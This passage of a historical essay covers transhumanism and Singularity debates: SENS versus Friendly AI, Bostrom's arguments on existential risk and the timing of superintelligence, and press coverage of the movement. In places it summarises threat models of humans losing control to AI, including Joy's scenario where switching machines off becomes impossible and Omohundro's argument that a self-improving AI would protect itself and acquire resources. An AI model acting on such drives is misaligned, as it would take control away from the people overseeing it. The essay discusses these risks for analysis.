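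The two sides differed partly about dates. A cure for ageing that is thirty years away will come too late to matter much if superintelligence arrives in ten. But if superintelligence is a century away, nearly everyone now alive will die first unless medicine saves them. In his video answers, Yudkowsky said that he had "no idea" when an unfriendly AI might appear, but that he was not behaving as if people could safely take until 2050. De Grey gave well-funded researchers an even chance of reaching escape velocity within 25 to 30 years.

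As of late 2026, the donor's guess that SENS would produce results first looks wrong, because AI has advanced much faster than treatments for ageing. Some life extensionists have changed their expectations accordingly. The campaigner Zoltan Istvan told Clarke in an interview for the magazine *Merion West* that he still supported work on ageing but now expected people to become digital beings before biologists could reverse it.

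Partial success was more likely to be useful in SENS than in work on Friendly AI. A treatment that removed only one kind of damage might still prevent some disease, whereas Yudkowsky thought that an AI with almost the right goals could still be fatal. A donor who wanted to be fairly sure of doing some good therefore had a reason to choose SENS, even if Friendly AI had the larger expected benefit.

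The two causes also differed in how much extra money they could use. De Grey wanted about $100 million a year, and the SENS Foundation spent only about $800,000 in 2009, so it could have used far more. Yudkowsky thought the world spent absurdly little on Friendly AI, but he did not want billions. He feared that so much money would attract prestigious people whose noise would drown out the sensible ones. He expected the outcome to depend on something like "nine people and a brain in a box in a basement". If he was right, a very rich donor could have funded everything useful at the Singularity Institute and still had most of the money left for SENS.

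The deepest disagreement was about whether people who don't exist yet should count. Ageing kills people who are already alive. Extinction would kill them too, and would also prevent anyone from being born after them.

### What a second of delay costs

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, tried to work out how many future lives are at stake. He took the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, and assumed that it contains 10¹³ stars. An advanced civilisation might get 10⁴² computer operations per second from each star, and he put the human brain at 10¹⁷ or fewer. The supercluster could then run this many minds at once:

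10¹³ × 10⁴² / 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸

If each life lasts about a century, every century of delay in settling the supercluster loses 10³⁸ possible lives, or about 3 × 10²⁸ a second, which Bostrom rounded up to 10²⁹. For readers who doubt that a computer could run a mind, he also made a far more cautious estimate, which assumes ten billion ordinary human beings living around each star. The loss is still more than 10¹³ lives a second.

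Bostrom concluded that preventing extinction matters more than speed, because extinction would lose the whole future and a delay only a little of it. He held this even though getting to the stars one second earlier would create more lives than any ordinary charity could hope to save.

Suppose the usable future lasts *T* years and produces value at a steady rate. A delay of *d* years loses a share *d*/*T* of the total. Cutting the risk of extinction by Δ*p* gains an expected share of Δ*p*. The two are equal when

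*d* = Δ*p* × *T*

Galaxies last for billions of years. If the future lasts one billion years, cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of 10 million years. Bostrom put the figure at "over 10 million years" and concluded that anyone who wants to maximise total wellbeing should simply minimise existential risk.

This comparison doesn't depend on the exact number of possible lives, so nobody has to settle whether computers can run minds. But the conclusion does depend on the moral claim, which many people reject, that creating a happy person is good in much the same way as helping one who already exists. It also assumes that the future would be worth living in and that people today can change the risk. Bostrom argued that even the slightest effect on the risk would be enough. That makes the argument powerful but hard to use, because nobody can measure an effect that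 small or even be sure that it reduces the risk.

Bostrom also considered the view that only people who exist, or who will exist anyway, count morally. If none of them will live long enough to see space colonised, extinction would shorten six billion lives by an average of about 40 years. Bostrom thought this would be a disaster on roughly the scale of world poverty or disease, so a donor would have to compare the causes in detail.

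Some people now alive might live long enough to benefit from a Singularity or from medicine that defeats ageing. Bostrom thought it would be overconfident to put the chance of this below 1 per cent. These people could gain perhaps billions of years of experience, but only if both they and humanity survive. Someone who cares only about people now alive therefore has to balance the risk of extinction against the risk of death from old age, and has much more reason to want technology quickly than someone who also cares about future generations.

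Readers tended to remember the first half of Bostrom's paper. Peter (2007), in *Astronomical Waste*, a post on the Bayesian Investor Blog, took the paper to mean that under most reasonable moral views that are not wholly selfish or very parochial, philanthropy should go mainly to preventing extinction. The second half is less decisive, because someone who wants to help all eight billion living people is neither selfish nor especially parochial, but still has a real choice under Bostrom's argument.

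Peter also thought some readers might overestimate the chance that other civilisations already occupy most of the universe. If other civilisations do, human extinction would waste less, because they would use the stars instead.

### The dragon

The same philosopher wrote one of the best-known arguments for hurrying to end ageing, *The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant* (Bostrom, 2002), which the *Journal of Medical Ethics* published in 2005. In the story, a dragon demands 10,000 people to eat every day, and eventually 100,000. The king builds a railway to deliver the victims and employs clerks to track whose turn it is. His adviser on morality says that being eaten gives human life its dignity. When scientists ask for money to build a missile that could kill the dragon, the king is too busy hunting tigers and rattlesnakes to read their petition.

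Public pressure finally persuades the king, and twelve years later the missile kills the dragon. The king is glad, but he asks why they started so late, when they could have killed it five or ten years earlier and saved millions of people.

Nick Bostrom's "The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant" represents ageing as a dragon. Bostrom wrote that if a cure for ageing arrived in 25 years instead of 24, more people than live in Canada would die as a result, or about 70 a minute. He urged people to "stop faffing about".

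The fable also contains a choice between speed and safety. A week before the launch date, the chief scientist tells the king that the missile is ready. Launching at once would save 700,000 people, but a miss would set the project back about four years. The king thinks for almost an hour, then orders her to check everything again.

He could have worked out whether this was right. At 100,000 deaths a day, 146 million people die in four years and 700,000 die in a week, which is about 0.5 per cent as many. The extra week of checks would therefore save lives on balance if it lowered the chance of a miss by more than half a percentage point. That seems quite likely after twelve years of work on a machine that nobody has ever used.

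The fable and the 2003 paper are compatible. In the fable, people should start at once and take care at the end. The king can also build another missile if the first one fails, while a superintelligence that killed everyone would leave nobody to try again. But a donor who read only the fable would probably give to SENS, and one who read only the paper would probably give to prevent extinction.

### A break-even point for people now alive

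The same method gives a rough answer to the dispute over priorities. Suppose that ageing kills 100,000 people a day, or 36.5 million a year, and that the world has 6.8 billion people, as it did when the donor asked his question. Putting AI safety first delays the end of ageing by *D* years but lowers the risk of extinction by Δ*p*. If every life counts equally and no one else counts, the two options are equally good when

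36.5 million × *D* = 6.8 billion × Δ*p*

Each year of delay therefore has to lower the risk by about 0.54 percentage points. The last column of the table shows the same comparison when all possible lives count, assuming a future of one billion years.

| Delay in ending ageing | Lives lost | Cut in risk needed, people now alive | Cut in risk needed, all possible lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 36.5 million | 0.54 points | 0.0000001 points |
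| 10 years | 365 million | 5.4 points | 0.000001 points |
| 30 years | 1.1 billion | 16 points | 0.000003 points |

Reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of just under two years if only people now alive count, or 10 million years if all possible lives count. Two people who agree on every fact about AI and ageing could therefore still give to different charities if they disagree about whose lives count.

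Counting years of life changes the result somewhat. Suppose the cure adds only 30 years. Someone who dies of ageing during the delay loses those 30 years, but someone who dies in a catastrophe also loses about 40 years of ordinary life. The break-even point then falls to about 0.23 points for each year of delay. If the cure adds 1,000 years, the break-even point is about 0.52 points, because the 40 ordinary years hardly matter.

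Doubts about whether the cure would ever work make little difference when the gain is that large, because they reduce the expected losses from delay and from extinction by nearly the same proportion.

The example overstates the delay at stake in the donor's choice, since his $1,000 could not have moved the end of ageing by even an hour. He had to compare a tiny effect on that date with a tiny effect on the risk of extinction. If a billion dollars would bring the cure forward by ten years, as de Grey thought, the same billion spent on AI would have to cut the risk of extinction by more than 5.4 percentage points to do more for people then alive. That would be impossible if the risk was 5 per cent, but possible if it was 50 per cent and researchers knew what to do. Yudkowsky thought the risk was very high, while many life extensionists had hardly considered it.

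### Surgery or Russian roulette

Bostrom returned to the interests of living people more than twenty years later. By then the choice was more about how soon to build a superintelligence than where to donate. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at MIRI, had called for a worldwide ban. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) replied that people would also die if nobody built one. He compared building it to a dangerous operation on a patient who will otherwise die of heart disease, and rejected critics' comparison to Russian roulette, in which a healthy person risks death for nothing.

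His simplest model gives the average person 40 more years without superintelligence. If all goes well, a superintelligence ends ageing and keeps everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives them about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. With a chance *x* of disaster, building it raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any *x* below about 97 per cent. The threshold depends heavily on the cure for ageing. If a superintelligence adds only 20 years, for a total of 60, the highest acceptable risk falls to 33 per cent.

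Most people may refuse a gamble even if it would raise average life expectancy. Bostrom noted that few would accept a coin toss that could either double their remaining life or end it immediately. When he accounted for this caution, the best launch dates moved later, though usually not by much.

The 97 per cent figure also compares building a superintelligence immediately with never building it. People could instead wait while researchers make it safer. In Bostrom's model, a share *m*₀ of the population dies each year before the launch and a much smaller share *m*₁ dies each year afterwards. The risk of disaster starts at *p*₀ and falls at a rate *r*. The best time to wait is

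*t* = (1/*r*) ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

or no time at all if this comes out negative. The rule behind the formula is that people should keep waiting as long as another year lowers the risk by more than it costs in deaths. These are some of the delays that *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
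|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of its level | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Launching AI early is usually better if progress on safety is very slow, because waiting achieves little. It is also better if progress is very fast, because the work is soon done. Long waits make sense mainly when the starting risk is high and progress is fairly slow.

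These delays are probably too short. To get an average of 40 remaining years, Bostrom assumed that 2.5 per cent of people die every year, starting now. But he also wrote that 170,000 people die each day, which is less than 0.8 per cent a year in a world of about 8.2 billion. The rate is that low because most people are still too young to be near death. In the first years of waiting, about a third as many people would therefore die as his model assumes. With the actual death rate, which would rise slowly as today's population aged, the eight-month wait in the table becomes roughly ten years.

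Bostrom's more detailed models separate the time before a superintelligence is ready from the time after. He expected safety research to go fastest just after the system was ready, when researchers could test it directly and use it to help them. He therefore suggested moving quickly towards the capability and then pausing for some months or a few years before using it fully, an approach he summarised as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He warned that a badly designed pause could become permanent or drive the work into secret or military projects.

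*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) had also found that some risk could be worth taking. It weighed the danger of launching a superintelligence against the other dangers humanity faces while it waits. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be rational for humanity as a whole. He added that selfish people who wanted to survive should accept even more risk. This is worrying because the people who decide when to launch may be old, and may care more about their own lives than about future generations.

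In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström called Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* an argument for speeding up AI, a position he found "abhorrent" in the present circumstances. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, a critic predicted that people would quote its surgery comparison in favour of acceleration and forget the assumptions behind it. Bostrom answered that he did not think the interests of existing people were the only ones that mattered. He said he had studied them separately because they might form one part of a more plausible moral view. He had also planned to cover future generations, but left them out because the paper was already long.

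His paper also gives life extensionists an argument that the donor did not use. If medicine could greatly slow ageing, people could accept a much longer wait for a safe superintelligence. Bostrom imagined treatments arriving within five years that cut the rate of age-related decline by 90 per cent. About as many people would then die over the next 45 years as now die in four and a half, so a 50-year wait would involve fewer deaths than a ten-year wait does today. Researchers would have that time to work on safety, and most people now alive could still expect to see the result. But the treatments, or at least good evidence that they were coming, would have to arrive before the superintelligence did. Bostrom thought this more plausible if superintelligence was still several decades away.

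## How the press and outside critics received the movement

Few people outside the movement followed its arguments about ageing and AI on email lists and blogs. Most who heard of transhumanism or the Singularity in the 2000s probably learned of it from newspapers and magazines, often from a reporter who had spent a day or two at a conference. However, a computer scientist wrote one of the first widely read articles, which was about the dangers of new technology.

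### Bill Joy's warning

Bill Joy of Sun Microsystems met Kurzweil in a hotel bar in the autumn of 1998. Kurzweil was telling the philosopher John Searle that people would become robots or merge with them, and Searle replied that robots could not be conscious. Joy had thought of intelligent robots as science fiction, but he respected Kurzweil's record as an inventor. Kurzweil gave Joy part of a forthcoming book, which made Joy more uneasy.

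In *Why the future doesn't need us*, a long essay in the April 2000 issue of *Wired*, Bill Joy (2000) argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics pose a different kind of threat from nuclear weapons. A nuclear bomb takes rare materials and closely guarded information. The new technologies might take only knowledge, so a small group or even one person could misuse them. Their products might also copy themselves. "A bomb is blown up only once", he wrote, whereas one robot can become many. He added that companies were developing these technologies openly and for profit, which would make them harder to contain than research in a weapons laboratory.

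Joy expected that by 2030 people could build machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000. That would require computing power to double every eighteen months, the usual pace of Moore's law. He thought such machines would be powerful enough to do what Kurzweil and Moravec envisioned. But he had spent his career trying to make software reliable, and he doubted that people could design a replacement for themselves without serious mistakes.

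Joy took his account of how people might lose control from a passage in Kurzweil's book. In it, people let machines make more and more decisions because the machines decide better, until society is so complicated that nobody could run it without them and turning them off would be suicidal. Joy learned only when he turned the page that Kurzweil was quoting Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs had killed three people. Joy considered Kaczynski criminally insane but thought the argument deserved an answer. The danger it describes differs from the one that worried Yudkowsky because it requires no sudden leap in intelligence and could arise even if every machine did what its makers intended.

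Joy considered having people spread into space, but most would have to stay behind. He also considered building defences, such as the nanotechnological immune system that Drexler had proposed for the living world, but such a defence might attack what it was supposed to protect. He saw only one realistic choice, "relinquishment", which meant limiting the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. His model was the American decision to give up biological weapons, which was followed by an international treaty in 1972. He admitted that inspectors would have to look inside companies and computer networks, which would compromise privacy and trade secrets.

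The Biological Weapons Convention is a weaker precedent than Joy suggested, because the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme for nearly twenty years. Joy also paid little attention to making machines safe, beyond mentioning Moravec's idea that laws could require robots to be "nice". The Singularity Institute, which began three months after Joy's essay appeared, eventually devoted itself entirely to that problem.

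By July 2000 Joy's essay was "getting a lot of buzz", according to Karin (2000), the director of an American supercomputing partnership, and Joy had repeated his worries on CNN. Nine years later, a *New York Times* article that *Commonweal* quoted still used Joy as the example of a scientist who found the intelligence explosion plausible and unnerving.

### "The world's most dangerous idea"

One of Joy's lesser worries was that genetic engineering might divide humanity into unequal species and so undermine democracy. In 2004 Francis Fukuyama, a political scientist and member of the US President's Council on Bioethics, made a similar worry his main argument against transhumanism. The magazine *Foreign Policy* had asked eight prominent intellectuals which idea would most threaten human welfare if people embraced it, and he chose transhumanism.

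Francis Fukuyama was a bioconservative, a critic who holds that technology should not be used to alter human nature. In *Transhumanism* (2004), he made fun of the movement's websites and its members' plans to freeze themselves. But he thought the movement was dangerous because its goals looked reasonable. Human beings are "a pretty sorry mess", he wrote, and it seems sensible to want to make them stronger, cleverer and longer-lived. He feared that society would adopt transhumanism gradually, as people accepted one attractive drug or gene therapy after another without noticing the moral cost.

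Fukuyama most feared the loss of equality. When Thomas Jefferson wrote in 1776 that all men are created equal, the phrase did not cover women or black people. Advanced societies accepted that being human entitles a person to equal rights only after long political struggles. Fukuyama thought this acceptance depends on the belief that all people share an essence that matters far more than their differences in colour, beauty or intelligence. He asked what rights people who changed that essence would claim over those they left behind, and whether anyone could stay unenhanced once others had moved ahead. Parents who disliked the idea might still feel forced to enhance a child who would otherwise be unable to compete. People in poor countries would probably have no choice, because they could not pay for enhancement.

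Three left-leaning bioethicists, George Annas, Lori Andrews and Rosario Isasi, predicted that posthumans would see ordinary people as inferior, "fit for slavery or slaughter", and that ordinary people might attack first out of fear. In their account, each side has a reason to strike first, so a war could start even if most people on both sides wanted peace.

This argument is about the balance of power between people and does not depend on a mysterious human essence. Up to now, even the most powerful people have depended on others for labour, soldiers and taxes, and the gap in ability between any two groups has been small enough for the weaker one to resist. A class of people who were far cleverer, lived for centuries and had machines to do their work might not need anybody else's consent. Everyone else would then keep their rights only as long as the enhanced chose to respect them.

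Fukuyama also argued that human traits depend on one another. People who were never aggressive could not defend themselves, he wrote, and people who never felt jealousy could not love. In his view, changing one trait would therefore change others in ways nobody could foresee. He wanted people to treat human nature with the humility that environmentalists had taught them to feel towards the rest of nature.

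Ronald Bailey, the science correspondent of the libertarian magazine *Reason*, replied in *Transhumanism* that people have been escaping their biological limits since someone first sharpened a stick to kill an animal, and that vaccines, contraception and the telephone continued the process. He answered the point about the package with the example of depression. He argued that most people never become suicidally depressed and are no less human for it, and that people who take antidepressants often feel the drugs restore their true selves.

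On equality, Bailey argued that political rights have never rested on biology. Slavery and tyranny were common when nobody was enhanced, and a liberal society applies the same law to the brilliant and the stupid. He saw no reason it could not also do so for the enhanced and the unenhanced. He expected the first enhancements to be pills and injections that nearly everyone could have. He thought safe genetic engineering, which would come later, would reduce inequality by letting parents give their children genes for health and intelligence that luckier children already had.

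Bailey's history shows that biological similarity does not guarantee equal rights, but it does not resolve Fukuyama's doubt that equal rights would survive without that similarity. The point about luckier children is good, but it covers only genes that some people already have, and transhumanists wanted to go well beyond the present human range. Bailey did not say whether anyone could realistically refuse enhancement once others had it. His best reply was that liberal institutions have increasingly stopped technologically superior groups from wiping out weaker ones. That is encouraging, but those institutions have never had to restrain a group with such a large and permanent advantage.

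Bostrom published his own answer on Betterhumans and, in a shorter form, in *Foreign Policy*. *Transhumanism* (Bostrom, 2004) objected to the idea that a unique human essence gives people their rights. If rights depend instead on something like the capacity to act morally, a posthuman would have them too, and an ordinary person would not lose them. This argument addresses who ought to have rights, but not who would be strong enough to take them away.

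Other transhumanists welcomed being called dangerous. Discover's *The Most Dangerous Idea in the World* accepted the label and said that supporters of enhancement "must raze human nature itself". Bailey had tried to persuade readers that enhancement only continued what people had always done, but this essay told them that Fukuyama had understood the project correctly.

In his two-page essay, Fukuyama named no transhumanists and did not mention AI or the Singularity. He also did not mention that the World Transhumanist Association's FAQ had already suggested using taxes to pay for poor people's enhancements.

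### Reporting the conferences

Journalists covered the first Singularity Summit in May 2006, and a blog post, *Is the singularity near?* (2006), collected some of the coverage. The *San Francisco Chronicle* previewed the summit under a headline about "machines more powerful than their creators", and Kurzweil's hometown newspaper ran a friendly profile called "The age of Ray Kurzweil". Kurzweil's publicist wrote a series of posts from the hall.

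The organisers encouraged the attention to Kurzweil. Their press release, *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13* (2006), described the Singularity as the creation of superintelligence, but it also offered reporters a confident quotation from Kurzweil, the keynote speaker, who defined it as a period of very rapid technological change.

The Associated Press covered the second Summit in September 2007, and its story appeared around the world under very different headlines. AP's *Techies Ponder Computers Smarter Than Us* (2007) became *Scientists Fear Day Computers Become Smarter Than Humans* at Fox News, and the English-language newspaper China Daily ran the opening paragraphs as *Fear the machine* (2007). In *Holy Cow! It's A Computer.!Get In The Car!*, the technology site HotHardware attributed the Summit to "the slide rule/tin foil hat set" but conceded that the questions were interesting.

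The story quoted two speakers, Rodney Brooks and Yudkowsky, and put risk near the top. It reported that researchers wanted ethical guidelines to make sure AI helped people and didn't harm them. But it described Yudkowsky's greatest fear as a self-improving, amoral AI that "turns hostile", although he had long argued that an AI need not be hostile to be deadly. The story also gave Kurzweil's date for the Singularity as 2029 instead of 2045. It called him "director of the Singularity Institute", which sounds as if he ran it, although he was only a board member.

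The AP story placed Brooks's remark to the audience that "We and our world won't be us anymore" straight after the researchers' warning, so he seemed to share their alarm. His talk was actually fairly relaxed. *Impressions from the Singularity Summit 2007* (Corwin, 2007) reported Brooks's view that the Singularity would be a period, not an event. The only critics in the AP story were unnamed people who joked about a "nerdocalypse", although Google's Peter Norvig had raised a serious objection from the stage.

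Bailey, who was at the same Summit, wrote a much fuller report for *Reason*. He explained Yudkowsky's three schools, described the work or views of eleven people, and spent about half the article on whether a superintelligent AI would be safe. He reported the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro's argument that a self-improving AI would try to use resources efficiently, protect itself, acquire more resources and find new ways to reach its goals. The drive to acquire more could bring it into competition with people even if nobody had designed it to compete. Bailey also covered proposals for dealing with this. Hughes suggested that only governments should own such machines, as with nuclear weapons. The nanotechnology researcher J. Storrs Hall wanted AIs to have something like a conscience, and code that anyone could inspect.

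Bailey was not neutral. He replied to Hughes that governments were themselves "superhuman psychopaths", and he ended his article by hoping that the Singularity Institute would build a friendly AI before anyone else built an unfriendly one. But the article shows that a general magazine could explain the argument about risk in a few paragraphs.

Between these two Summits, the World Transhumanist Association held TransVision 2007 in Chicago. Danielle Egan reported on it for *New Scientist* in *Death special: The plan for eternal life* (2007), which opened with Anders Sandberg explaining how to slice a brain embedded in plastic and photograph each layer, as a first step towards uploading. Egan said she had come to find out whether transhumanists deserved their reputation as dangerous, and she let them make the case for and against it.

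Hughes said the association wanted fair access to new technology and global treaties to regulate it. Yudkowsky warned of "big trouble" if somebody carelessly built a self-improving AI. But Marvin Minsky, the 80-year-old co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, said that ordinary citizens "wouldn't know what to do with eternal life" and that scientists should not bear ethical responsibility for their inventions. Kurzweil spoke against regulation and taxpayer-funded healthcare. When people asked whether society would allow transhumanism, he said he could not recall a vote on whether to have an internet.

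Minsky's remark supported Fukuyama's case more than anything in Fukuyama's essay, because Minsky was a famous scientist who apparently thought that eternal life should be for people like him. The Center for Bioethics and Culture (2007), a bioconservative group in California, quoted both Minsky and Kurzweil as evidence that a small elite would make the important decisions. Egan had also reported that Hughes and other democrats in the movement were fighting this attitude.

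She complained that speakers mostly ignored poverty, pollution and war, although she also described Kurzweil's hope that nano-engineered solar panels would replace fossil fuels. A transhumanist blogger who knew her wrote in *New Scientist covers TransVision 2007* (2007) that she was a supporter and had done "a decent job", considering the publication.

### Why many scientists were unconvinced

The engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* devoted its June 2008 issue, *The Singularity*, to the subject. Glenn Zorpette's introduction, "Waiting for the Rapture", described a "technoindustrial rampage" in which machines would design smarter machines within days or weeks. The contributors ranged from Vinge and Hanson to firm sceptics. The physicist Richard Jones argued that tiny robots in the bloodstream would not work like small versions of ordinary machines, because molecules would constantly batter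 them and their surfaces would stick together. Living cells cope with these conditions by using soft, flexible parts, whereas Drexler had imagined rigid machinery. John Horgan argued that nobody knew the code in which brain cells represent thoughts, and that nobody could copy a mind without it.

At the 2007 Summit, Norvig objected that the data showed no acceleration. Bailey reported him as saying that the world economy had grown at a steady 1.6 per cent a year for a century. (The figure is probably for output per person, since total output grew faster.) Growth at that rate is exponential, but the doubling time stays at about 44 years, whereas Kurzweil claimed that progress itself was speeding up. Norvig said that life expectancy showed no acceleration either.

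Kurzweil replied that his forecasts were mainly about information technology and that economic statistics miss improvements in quality. For example, an Apple II computer cost about $7,800 in 2007 dollars, while a far better iMac cost $1,149. This is a fair point about computers, but it does not apply to life expectancy, which needs no adjustment for quality. Kurzweil's own plans depended on his forecast that people would live longer.

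Horgan made his most sustained attack in 2010, after the *New York Times* published what he called an "enormous puff piece" about Kurzweil. The newspaper had implied that readers should take the Singularity seriously because successful people did. In Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick*, Horgan answered that successful people also believe in resurrection and reincarnation. He then compared Kurzweil's claims with recent science. Kurzweil had written that the brain's design is simple enough to handle because it comes from the genome. But ten years after finishing a draft of the human genome, researchers had found few of the promised medical benefits and were "almost back to square one" in looking for the roots of common diseases. Targeted cancer drugs and Alzheimer's treatments had also disappointed. In each case, scientists had found more complexity as they looked more closely.

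Horgan thought the sceptic whom the *Times* had quoted, the physicist Jonathan Huebner, sounded "as kooky as Kurzweil". Huebner thought that innovation had peaked in 1873 or 1916, depending on how one measures it.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson gave a different reason for not spending his life on the Singularity. In *The Singularity Is Far*, he wrote that vastly easier questions had to come first and that nobody could yet answer them. His own field had taught him how far a clearly stated problem can be from a solution. *In the Year 9595*, a *Scientific American* column, asked whether IBM's Watson, the computer that beat the best human players of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, knew it had won. That question matters much less for an intelligence explosion than for uploading. A copy that feels nothing would be no use to the person who died, but a machine could design better machines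 without feeling anything.

In an interview years later, Horgan asked Yudkowsky why Horgan was wrong to call the Singularity an "escapist, pseudoscientific" fantasy. Yudkowsky replied, much as he had to Hughes in 2002, that psychoanalysing believers cannot settle a factual question.

He then argued that if intelligence became steeply harder to improve as it rose, the evolution of the human brain should have slowed to a halt, because mutations that bring very little benefit rarely spread through a population. Yet human ancestors kept getting smarter without growing brains hundreds of times larger than a chimpanzee's. He also saw no reason to think that human intelligence is close to a limit. People built computers almost as soon as they were smart enough, so human intelligence is probably near the lowest level at which a species can build one. This is a good argument against a limit just above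 the human level, but it is little help in estimating how fast an AI would improve, and it doesn't support Kurzweil's dates.

Horgan was right that scientists would not soon reverse-engineer the brain, but AI advanced without that, so the complexity of brains and genomes turned out to be a poor guide to how soon capable machines would come. In October 2009, *Forbes* quoted another sceptic, Ariel Rabkin, a third-year doctoral student at Berkeley. He said that "we're nowhere close" to AI comparable with humans and that nobody he worked with ever mentioned the Singularity. His colleagues' silence reflected what researchers were working on, which was also weak evidence about what would happen.

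In July 2009 the *New York Times* reported that a group of senior computer scientists was debating whether to limit research that might lead to a loss of human control. *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man*, a post by Strudelkugel on the technology site Slashdot, said their concerns ranged from machines that wage war to machines that answer customers' telephone calls.

### New York in 2009 and the cover of *Time*

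Rabkin's comments appeared in a report on the fourth Summit by Myers (2009), in *Machine Intelligence*. She described wild applause for Kurzweil, whom she called the Singularity's "main man", and attendees who had paid $498 each for a weekend ticket. Two hedge-fund managers had flown in from London because they considered the Singularity vital to long-term investing. The report covered the danger from AI in only one quotation, from Michael Vassar, the Singularity Institute's president, who said that people after the Singularity would be "as powerless as jellyfish".

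*Singularity Summit 2009* (Orban, 2009) lists a talk by Yudkowsky on how mental biases affect people's judgement of giant risks and one by Anna Salamon with a rough calculation of how important it is to know what matters. Myers mentioned neither. She gave more space to Brad Templeton's talk on driverless cars, which had videos and was a favourite with the audience.

*The New Atlantis*, a conservative journal about technology and society, blogged from the hall. It began its account of de Grey's talk with his beard, wondering whether he wore it to show how long he had been alive, and complained that he used more mathematics than he needed. In a later post, it criticised speakers for reusing old talks with a few words about the Singularity added at each end, but praised the physicist Michael Nielsen's explanation of quantum computing. John Derbyshire's report in the conservative magazine *National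 Review* was also mixed. He found "lots of calm good sense along with the hype", and wished he had heard more about software that would replace lawyers and doctors.

*Scientific American* sent the science writer Carl Zimmer to report on the movement and published his article in December 2010 under a headline asking whether people can live forever. The article said that the philosopher David Chalmers looked as though he might be insane, but was one of the world's leading philosophers of mind. It also explained his view of uploading, in which he compared waking up as a computer copy with waking up each morning after a night without consciousness. *Scientific American* (2010) quoted him as arguing that if each morning is a little like the start of a new person, and people accept that as survival, then they should accept uploading too.

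In February 2011, Time put the Singularity on the cover of all its editions worldwide, under the headline "2045: The Year Man Becomes Immortal". Big Think's *Will You Live Forever?* called the cover the most mainstream endorsement of the Singularity so far. Lev Grossman, who wrote the article, asked readers to suppress their "intellectual gag reflex" and consider the Singularity as a serious hypothesis.

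Grossman's article in Time (2011) was mostly about Kurzweil, from his appearance on a television game show at 17 to the 200 pills he was taking each day, with de Grey receiving the second most attention. Grossman described the 2010 Summit as "a curious blend of Davos and UFO convention". He also summarised Good's argument, reported a Harvard experiment in which an enzyme seemed to make prematurely aged mice younger, and cited the biologist Dennis Bray's point that a cell can be in vastly more states than an electronic switch.

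The headline presented Kurzweil's date for the Singularity as the date when death would end. The main discussion of danger from AI took about a hundred words. Grossman wrote that nobody could know what a superior machine would choose to do and that the Singularity Institute wanted such machines to be friendly. He called introducing a superior life form into one's own habitat "a basic Darwinian error". That phrase makes the danger sound like a struggle between species, whereas the institute worried about a machine pursuing a badly chosen goal.

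Unlike the movement's friends, the bioconservative lawyer Wesley J. Smith (2011) disliked what he called the article's "whiff of disdain for normal life". His answer to computers that took over their own development was simply to "pull the plug". This assumes that people would notice in time and could still manage without the machine, both of which the passage in Joy's essay had questioned.

### Were there patterns in the coverage?

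People in the movement could complain that journalists were interested in odd personalities, put immortality in the headline, treated Kurzweil as the whole movement's spokesman and left out the arguments about risk. The table shows which of these features appear in each of seven well-known pieces. The pieces were not chosen at random, so they cannot show how common each feature was in the press as a whole.

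| Piece | Dwells on odd people or habits | Immortality in headline | Kurzweil's part | Danger from AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joy, 2000 | No | No | Inspired the essay | A main subject |
| Fukuyama, 2004 | Briefly | No | None | None |
| AP, 2007 | No | No | Made the idea famous | Prominent |
| Bailey, 2007 | No | No | Leader of one school in three | About half the article |
| *Death special*, 2007 | Yes | Yes | "Unofficial prophet" | One paragraph |
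| Myers, 2009 | Briefly | No | "Main man" | One quotation |
| Time, 2011 | Yes | Yes | Main subject | About 100 words |

Six of the seven pieces mentioned danger from AI, so the complaint that they ignored risk is wrong as it stands. But most didn't explain the danger, and only Joy and Bailey described how a machine could become dangerous without malice. Readers of the others would have learned that some people feared superintelligent machines, and could easily have supposed that the fear came from films.

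Only two of the seven articles had immortality in the headline, but one of those headlines was on the cover of *Time*. Reports on later Summits also put immortality in their headlines. Mic's *Human Immortality*, on the 2012 meeting, quoted a speaker who called friendly AI "the key to saving the world". By then, ageing was a small part of the Summit's programme. Every reader has a stake in immortality and understands it at once, which is harder to say of the goals of a self-improving program.

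Profiles focused on personality. *When Humans & Machines Merge* told Kurzweil's story through his childhood and his dead father. Finkel (2010) opened *Life Begins at 140*, a *GQ* profile of de Grey, by asking, in cruder words, whether he was a fraud. Finkel also touched on the scientific dispute over de Grey's plan, mentioning the contest in which *Technology Review* had invited biologists to discredit it.

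Treating Kurzweil as the spokesman for everyone is the best documented of the four habits, because two writers admitted to it. *The New Atlantis* reported that de Grey took supplements on the same scale as Kurzweil, and its editors apologised after readers objected. The mistake hid the difference between slowing the damage of ageing and repairing it, which was the whole point of de Grey's plan.

Horgan interviewed Yudkowsky on video in 2008. In the introduction to a later interview, *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, Horgan admitted that the first conversation "didn't go well, because I assumed he was a disciple" of Kurzweil. This time he asked how Yudkowsky's views differed from Kurzweil's, and Yudkowsky gave him a long list. Yudkowsky did not think that Moore's law could be used to predict when AI would arrive, that people would merge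 with machines to produce the first superhuman minds, or that the first strong AI would come from copying the brain. He thought the world had changed more between 1930 and 1970 than between 1970 and 2010. Above all, he did not think that things would turn out well by default, and he considered it false to tell people that they would.

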